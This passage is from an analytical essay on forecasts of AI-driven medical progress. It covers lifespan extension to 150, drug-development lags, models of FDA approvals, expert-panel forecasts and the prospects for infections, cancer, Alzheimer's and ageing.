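Cancer causes about a fifth of deaths in the US, so a complete cure would add roughly as much to average life as the drug in the mortality trial. People who would have died young of cancer would gain far more. The formula probably overestimates the gain from curing a disease because it treats diseases as independent, while an old person who survives a heart attack is often frail in other ways.

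The gains grow as more diseases disappear. Removing the first 20% of deaths adds 2.6 years, but raising the share removed from 75% to 90% adds more than ten. A treatment that slowed ageing could delay many diseases at once, which is why researchers such as Nir Barzilai, who leads TAME, want to treat ageing directly.

### Could people live to 150?

Amodei suggests that AI could help double the human lifespan to about 150 within a decade of powerful AI arriving. He argues that this would be "on trend" for a century of progress made in a few years, because life expectancy almost doubled in the twentieth century, from about 40 to 75. He adds that drugs already extend the maximum lifespan of rats by 25% to 50%, and that some turtles live for 200 years. He thinks people might reach "escape velocity" once lifespans reach 150, with medicine adding more than a year to life expectancy each year.

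The trend is the weakest part of this argument. Much of the twentieth-century gain in life expectancy came from saving infants and children, and that gain can't be repeated. Amodei acknowledges that slowing ageing would require quite different treatments. Jeanne Calment, who had the longest confirmed human life, died in 1997 at 122, and nobody has come within two years of that age since. The turtles show that a vertebrate can live for two centuries, but they evolved to do so, and that doesn't mean a drug could make an adult human age as slowly.

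In a 2024 paper in *Nature Aging*, S. Jay Olshansky and colleagues argued against expecting large gains in life expectancy. They examined deaths from 1990 to 2019 in the US, Hong Kong and eight countries where people live longest. Life expectancy in the longest-lived populations rose by an average of 6.5 years over that period, but the gains were slowing almost everywhere. They concluded that no more than about 15% of women and 5% of men are likely to reach 100 in most countries this century.

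Predictions of this kind have a poor record. In 2002 the demographers Jim Oeppen and James Vaupel showed that the highest national life expectancy for women had risen by about three months a year since 1840, repeatedly passing limits that experts had proposed. Olshansky's team also says its forecast applies only if medicine does not markedly slow ageing, while Amodei's forecast assumes that it will. They therefore disagree mainly about whether and how soon medicine could do this, which past death rates cannot settle.

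David Sinclair of Harvard is one of the optimists. He argues that ageing comes largely from the loss of epigenetic information rather than from irreversible damage, in which case resetting cells could undo much of it. He has a financial interest in the idea as a co-founder of Life Biosciences. In 2000 the biologist Steven Austad, another optimist, bet Olshansky that someone already alive would still be living in 2150, at the age of 150, with the winnings to go to the winner's heirs.

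If the risk of death still doubled every eight years, halving it at every age would add about eight years of life. Adding 70 years this way would take almost nine halvings, a reduction of more than 400-fold. No combination of cures for single diseases looks capable of that. Even halving the speed of ageing from the age of 30 would raise the most common age of death only from about 87 to about 128, so reaching 150 would take either a greater slowing or repeated repair.

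If a treatment that powerful existed, the first evidence would come quickly. In the trial of 10,000 people, a drug that cut deaths by 90% would stand out within a month or two, because 70-year-olds taking it would be dying at the rate of people in their early 40s. It would take another 30 years to find out whether their death rate was still that low at 100.

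## What should a forecast of AI-driven medical progress assume?

A drug that slowed ageing could pass a trial in 70-year-olds within about seven years, but would take much longer to change how long most people live. Forecasts of medical progress often fail to distinguish between four outcomes: a discovery, a candidate treatment entering human trials, an approved treatment, and better health in the population. The table shows all four outcomes for the vaccine against human papillomavirus (HPV), which causes nearly all cervical cancers.

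| Outcome | HPV vaccine | Usual lag after the previous outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | 1983: researchers find a type of HPV in cervical tumours | – |
| Candidate enters human trials | Late 1990s | 2.5 to 13 years |
| Approved treatment | 2006 | 7 to 11 years |
| Better health in the population | 2020: a Swedish study finds 88% less cervical cancer among women vaccinated before 17 | Weeks to decades |

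Insilico took about 2.5 years to get from a target to its first human trial, while Minikel and colleagues found an average of 13 years between a genetic discovery and the first trial. The seven years come from Sertkaya and colleagues' figures for trials and review. The 11 years are IQVIA's ten-year median for clinical development plus one year for review.

The last lag depends on both biology and health systems. HPV usually takes more than a decade to cause cancer, so vaccinating girls at 12 prevents cancers that would appear in adulthood. Many girls also never get the vaccine. In 2023, 17 years after the first approval, only 27% of girls worldwide had received a dose.

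Amodei is more optimistic about this step. He argues that the process of developing drugs is cumbersome, but that doctors and patients generally use them once they exist, unlike many other technologies. The GLP-1 drugs support him, since about one in eight American adults had taken one by 2024. Hepatitis C is a counterexample. The FDA approved the first of the new, highly effective pills in 2013, and a few months of treatment cures about 95% of patients. By the end of 2022, only about 20% of people with the disease had received treatment. As a rough guide,

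benefit in the population = share of patients treated × benefit to each treated patient

so pills that cure 95% of the people who take them had cured about 19% of those who needed them.

### What published forecasts count

Some of the most specific forecasts come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of experts and superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting contests. The institute's *Wave 2* (2025) covers drug sales, and its *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* covers deaths and life expectancy. Metaculus' *How many drugs will be approved by the FDA in 2035?* (2020) and Manifold's *How many AI-generated drugs will be approved by the FDA* collect forecasts from the public. The table compares these with forecasts by Amodei, Benjamin Jones and Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind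 and runs Isomorphic Labs.

| Forecaster | Forecast | AI assumed | Due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, 2024 | 50 to 100 years of biological progress | "Powerful AI" that does all of a biologist's work | 5 to 10 years after it arrives |
| Amodei, 2026 | Cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness become "relics of the past" | Not stated | Before late 2036 |
| Hassabis | An end to disease is within reach | Not stated | About 2035, later 2036 |
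| Jones | Progress per dollar rises at most 2.25-fold if only today's machine tasks improve | Set by the user of the model | No date |
| LEAP experts | AI-discovered drugs bring in 5%, then 25%, of sales of recently approved US drugs | Whatever exists by then | 2030 and 2040 |
| LEAP experts | US life expectancy reaches 85 or 95 | Slow or rapid progress by 2030 | 2100 |
| Metaculus | The FDA approves about 65 drugs in a year | Whatever exists by then | 2035 |
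| Manifold | A 21% chance that the FDA has approved no AI-generated drug | Whatever exists by then | End of 2030 |

Amodei's forecast has become bolder. In 2024, the period it covered began only once powerful AI existed. *Can AI cure cancer?* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in November 2026 he told investors the four diseases would be gone in "less than a decade". The new forecast drops the condition about powerful AI and sets a deadline. It also predicts a change in the population's health, the slowest of the four outcomes, rather than progress in biology. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time. In a letter to investors, its seven founders wrote more cautiously that AI could bring cures "within reach".

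In April 2025, Hassabis told CBS News that the end of disease could be within reach in the next decade, and that AI might cut the time needed to design a drug from years to months or weeks. *The AI Breakthrough That Will Change Everything (Google DeepMind CEO Interview)* (2026) still gave the period as a decade 14 months later, which moves the deadline back. In February, Fortune (2026) reported a more useful forecast, that Isomorphic hoped to start human trials by the end of the year. In its November announcement of $5 billion in new funding, Isomorphic Labs (2026) described its results as preclinical and gave no date for a first trial. Hassabis also told an audience at MIT in December that a shortage of drug data and the length of trials hold back AI-designed medicines, according to Huxiu's *诺奖得主哈萨比斯最新访谈* (2026).

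Drug companies expect smaller changes. A survey described in Axios' *How AI is supercharging drug development* (2026) suggests that the number of development programmes could grow by more than 10% in three to five years. Pfizer's chief scientist, Chris Boshoff, wants to double how many promising drugs the company can successfully test in late-stage trials, and says AI is helping gradually. Both measures count drugs still in development, which may not lead to cures.

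### The sceptics

Critics of Amodei's latest forecast mostly point to the length of trials. Karl Lauterbach, a former German health minister, called it impossible to cure cancer, Alzheimer's and mental illness within ten years, as Constantin reports. MIT Technology Review reached the same conclusion because a new drug typically spends seven years in human testing, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). Seven years of testing would still fit within the ten, so the length of trials alone does not rule out a cure for one disease by 2036. The stronger objection is that ten years leaves time for only one or two attempts, and most first attempts fail.

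Jeff Leiden, executive chairman of Vertex Pharmaceuticals, was blunter, calling such forecasts "complete BS". Shrivastav's *AI To End Cancer, Alzheimer's & Heart Disease?* reports that Vertex had evaluated about 50 AI companies, asking them to analyse 10,000 compounds, and that none independently produced a viable drug. This is evidence about the tools Vertex tried, but weaker evidence about an AI that could also run the experiments.

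In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish the invention of a technology from its adoption. They expect AI to transform society over decades because people and institutions change slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They give no date for any medical result, so their view is harder to test than Amodei's. Unlike Amodei, they also assume that AI will remain a tool under human control and will not replace whole research organisations.

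### What the expert panel adds

The panel's forecast of AI's share of drug sales is a poor guide to how much patients will benefit. Experts expected a share of 25% in 2040 and superforecasters expected 45%, but nearly every company may use AI to find drugs by then, which would push the share towards 100% even if the drugs were no better or more numerous than before. The definition of an AI-discovered drug also matters in the short term. In a 2024 analysis cited by IntuitionLabs, only 67 of 6,147 drugs in clinical development had AI-discovered molecules, and 24 involved AI-discovered targets. Whether a single successful drug such as zasocitinib counts could therefore decide whether the forecast of 1.6% for 2027 looks too high or too low.

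Experts also disagree with company leaders about how soon AI will advance. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the panel's median date for artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most mental tasks) is 2050. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) likewise found that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts fell far short of what AI company leaders were saying. Two people who agree completely about biology can still give very different dates for a cure if one expects such AI in 2028 and the other in 2050.

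The life expectancy forecast avoids this problem by specifying AI's capabilities. In the rapid scenario, as AIgazine describes it, AI outperforms people at software engineering by 2030 and makes major medical breakthroughs on its own. Even then, the median expert expects US life expectancy to rise only from 79 to 95 by 2100. The panel therefore disagrees with Amodei about medicine as well as AI.

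The panel may be too cautious. In 2025 it gave AI a 10% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2027. OpenAI's Yang–Mills proof of October 2026 settles half of one. One such surprise does not show that the panel is usually wrong, and proofs are much easier to check than drugs. But the survey's four groups of experts were computer scientists, economists, people from industry and policy researchers, with no group of doctors or biologists.

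### A 13-year programme

Suppose a drug programme spends five years in the laboratory, seven in human trials and one in review. The total is 13 years, which is within the 12 to 15 years OpenAI gives for the full path from research to approval.

| Change | Before trials | Trials | Review | Total | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 7 | 1 | 13 years | – |
| Work before trials becomes ten times as fast | 0.5 | 7 | 1 | 8.5 years | 1.5 |
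| Trials also take half as long | 0.5 | 3.5 | 1 | 5 years | 2.6 |

A thousandfold speed-up before trials, the efficiency gain Hassabis mentioned to Fortune, would save less than six months more than a tenfold one. The result also does not depend much on the exact figures. If trials took 8.3 years, the median OpenAI gives for clinical development, the two speed-ups would be 1.5 and 2.5.

Assuming six months before trials is already very ambitious, since preparing the first application alone now takes more than a year. One sign that this could change would be the FDA accepting an application whose preclinical evidence came entirely from computer simulation. The RAND Forecasting Initiative has asked forecasters whether that will happen by the end of 2035. It notes that regulators generally use such evidence to complement laboratory and animal tests.

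The programme can also be used to check Amodei's date. A drug that started in December 2026 on the 8.5-year schedule would win approval in mid-2035 and have little more than a year to reach patients before his deadline. On the five-year schedule, it would have about five years.

### Approvals in the first and second decades

To see what this means for an industry, suppose that 400 drugs a year enter human trials and one in eight wins approval. That produces 50 approvals a year, close to the recent US figure. An AI then speeds up every new programme, while programmes already under way keep their old schedule and success rate. They continue to deliver 50 approvals a year until year 13. If a new programme takes L years, where L is less than ten, and new programmes eventually deliver R approvals a year, then

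approvals in the first ten years = 500 + (10 − L) × R

| Change | L | R | Approvals in years 1–10 | Approvals in years 11–20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 50 | 500 | 500 |
| Faster work before trials | 8.5 | 50 | 575 | 650 |
| The same, with trials half as long | 5 | 50 | 750 | 650 |
| Faster work before trials, with success doubled to one in four | 8.5 | 100 | 650 | 1,150 |
| Faster work before trials, with twice as many programmes | 8.5 | 100 | 650 | 1,150 |
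| All of these | 5 | 200 | 1,500 | 2,150 |

Shorter trials matter most in the first decade, while better success rates and more programmes matter most in the second. If companies had already doubled their success rates and number of programmes, halving the length of trials would raise approvals in the first decade from 800 to 1,500 but leave approvals in the second at 2,150.

The first-decade figures are probably too low if shorter trials also help drugs already in development. If every unfinished stage of existing programmes sped up, the third row would show 900 approvals in the first decade and 500 in the second.

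Doubling the success rate would give the same number of approvals as doubling the number of programmes, but with fewer trial patients. At the trial sizes reported by Sertkaya and colleagues, companies would need twice as many patients a year to run twice as many programmes. If success doubled because twice as many drugs passed Phase II, they would need about 1.7 times as many patients as now, since more drugs would go on to large Phase III trials. Doing both would take about 3.4 times as many.

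Fifty years of approvals at the present rate would total 2,500 drugs, which is the lower end of Amodei's forecast if progress is measured by approvals. To reach that total in ten years, the industry would need about a 27-fold increase in yearly output if programmes take 8.5 years, or an eightfold increase if they take five. If trials and review together took one year, as Amodei suggests, L would be 1.5 and a fivefold increase would be enough. His forecast is therefore consistent with his assumptions, but very sensitive to the one about trials.

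Approvals are an imperfect measure of progress. One drug that prevents most heart attacks would do more good than a hundred slightly better versions of existing cancer drugs. The Metaculus forecast of about 65 approvals in 2035 has the same weakness. It also came from only 19 people in late 2024, and the middle half of their combined forecast ran from 38 to 114.

### Rounds of learning from patients

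Even a very capable AI will sometimes choose the wrong target, then have to learn from the failure and try again. The number of successive attempts that fit into a decade therefore matters, as well as the number of drugs. Phase II, the first real test of benefit, ends about 4.2 years after Phase I starts, according to Sertkaya and colleagues' figures.

| Time to design and prepare the next drug | Time to an informative result in patients | Complete rounds in ten years |
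|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 4.2 years | 1 |
| 6 months | 4.2 years | 2 |
| 6 months | 2.1 years | 3 |
| 6 months | 1 year | 6 |
| 6 months | 3 months | 13 |

Amodei assumes that a drug will need "a few tries", which fits the middle rows. Companies can run hundreds of trials in each round, so an AI could learn a lot from three rounds. But if researchers don't understand a disease, as with Alzheimer's, one round may show only that a whole group of targets was wrong.

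The last row shows why small, early trials could be valuable. A trial that takes biopsies from 20 patients after three months could show whether a drug reached its target and changed the diseased tissue, though it would not win approval for the drug.

### Which assumptions matter most?

A forecast should state at least six assumptions. The table gives a low and a high case for each. Its last two columns show how the best case above (1,500 approvals in the first decade and 2,150 in the second) changes if only the assumption in that row is low.

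| Assumption | Low case | High case | Years 1–10 | Years 11–20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disease type | Trials take ten years, because the last one must follow patients for about five | Trials take 3.5 years | 500 | 1,850 |
| Regulation and administration | Trials still take seven years | Trials take 3.5 years | 800 | 2,150 |
| Predictive validity | One drug in eight succeeds | One in four succeeds | 1,000 | 1,150 |
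| Trial capacity | No room for more programmes | Room for twice as many | 1,000 | 1,150 |
| Access to data | Better success rates arrive four years late | Data are available at once | 1,100 | 2,150 |
| AI's ability to act in the physical world | Work before trials becomes twice as fast | It becomes ten times as fast | 1,100 | 2,150 |

A forecast should vary by disease type. Osteoporosis trials that count fractures are an example of the low case. The high case requires an outcome that appears early or a drug with a very large effect, so companies cannot reach it for every disease by working faster.

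**Regulation and administration.** The trend supports the low case. According to OpenAI, the average length of clinical trials grew from 83.1 months (2008–2013) to 89.8 months (2014–2018). The high case would require regulators and companies to remove nearly all of the "dead time" that Makary described and some of the testing. Regulators could also accept weaker evidence. In Asimov Press's debate, one contributor would accept some drugs that work poorly in exchange for more drugs overall, while another feared that companies would profit from misleading surrogate endpoints. Either way, looser standards would increase approvals more than they improved health.

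**Predictive validity.** AI-discovered drugs have so far passed Phase II about as often as other drugs, which supports the low case. In support of the high case, drugs with genetic evidence behind them already succeed somewhat more often than one time in four, but nobody has shown that AI can raise the rate this much for the many diseases without clear genetic clues.

The low case for trial capacity is Booth's prediction of a queue. If trials were as simple as RECOVERY, twice as many programmes would be possible for common diseases, but doubling the number for rare diseases would be much harder.

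**Access to data.** The four-year delay is roughly the time until the EU's rules on genomic data take effect. By contrast, getting access to All of Us data typically takes about a day. But no access rule will help if the necessary measurements don't exist yet, and a thousandfold increase in cell data could take six to 25 years.

An AI that advises scientists could plausibly double the speed of their work, as Hebenstreit and colleagues assume for current systems. A tenfold gain would require robots that can run most experiments without people, and so far robots can do so reliably only for a narrow range of tasks.

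Trial length matters most for forecasts of ten years or less, while success rates and the number of patients matter more for a 20-year forecast. The list stops at approval, so a forecast about health must also state how quickly and how widely people will use the new treatments.

### Infections

Infections are the best candidates for very fast progress, because a trial of an antibiotic or antiviral drug can show a benefit within weeks, and researchers can usually see whether the drug kills the microbe before they test it in patients. Prevention trials are slower when few people catch the disease, which is why a Phase III trial of the tuberculosis vaccine M72/AS01E that began in 2024 enrolled about 20,000 people.

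Population health depends heavily on access to care. Tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria killed about 2.5 million people in 2023. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expects 1.65 million deaths from these diseases in 2050 if AI progress is slow and 500,000 if it is rapid. Many panellists doubted that AI-discovered treatments would be a key factor in the near term, citing poverty and weak health systems. Several thought AI might save more lives by reducing poverty. Similarly, Amodei thinks AI could make nearly all natural infections preventable and treatable, but that wiping them out everywhere also depends on reducing poverty and inequality.

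### Cancer

Tumour shrinkage is often visible within a few months, so early-phase cancer trials can be quick. Trials in early-stage cancer take longer, because surgery has already removed the tumour and researchers have to wait to see whether it returns. Amodei is especially hopeful about drugs that stop cancer at its earliest stages, but these would need some of the longest trials.

He considers a reduction of 95% or more in cancer deaths possible, pointing out that death rates have fallen by about 2% a year for decades. If that continued for t years, the remaining share would be

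0.98^t

After 50 years the death rate would be 64% lower, and after 100 years 87% lower. A 95% reduction would take almost 150 years. His cancer forecast therefore requires more than the century of progress he expects from AI. Part of the past decline also came from people quitting smoking and from earlier diagnosis, which better drugs cannot repeat. Cancer is many diseases, so a decade could easily bring cures for some types and little change for others.

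### Chronic disease

The obstacles to progress differ greatly among chronic diseases. For diabetes, high blood pressure and high cholesterol, regulators already accept blood tests or blood pressure readings as measures of success, so a trial can show an effect within months. Trials for depression usually last only six to eight weeks, but researchers still don't know what causes the illness in most patients, so better data should help more than faster trials.

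Scarce data and slow validation both make it difficult to prevent Alzheimer's. Amodei thinks that prevention may be fairly simple once scientists understand the disease, but that existing damage may be very hard to reverse. The A4 trial, which began in 2014, tested the antibody solanezumab in older people who had signs of Alzheimer's in the brain but no symptoms. It treated each person for about four and a half years and reported in 2023 that the drug did not slow cognitive decline. Unless an early marker proves reliable, researchers will have time for only one such trial in a decade.

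### Ageing

Treatments for ageing have the longest lags, and forecasts about them need the most careful wording. The Global Burden of Disease Study projects that life expectancy worldwide will rise by 4.9 years for men and 4.2 years for women between 2022 and 2050, mainly because of public health measures, according to Medical Xpress (2024). A forecaster should credit AI only with gains beyond those already expected from existing trends.

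The panel's rapid scenario would add 16 years to US life expectancy by 2100. If the risk of death still doubled every eight years of age, medicine would have to remove about three quarters of the risk at every age to achieve this. The slow scenario would add six years, which would require removing about 40%. Either would be an enormous achievement, but would leave life expectancy far below Amodei's 150 years.

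The panel forecasts period life expectancy, which combines the death rates of people of every age in a single year. It would jump as soon as death rates fell, long before anyone had lived the extra years. If a treatment in 2036 cut the risk of death by three quarters at every age, official life expectancy could reach about 95 within a year or two. That figure would still assume the treatment keeps working for decades, which no trial could have tested by then.
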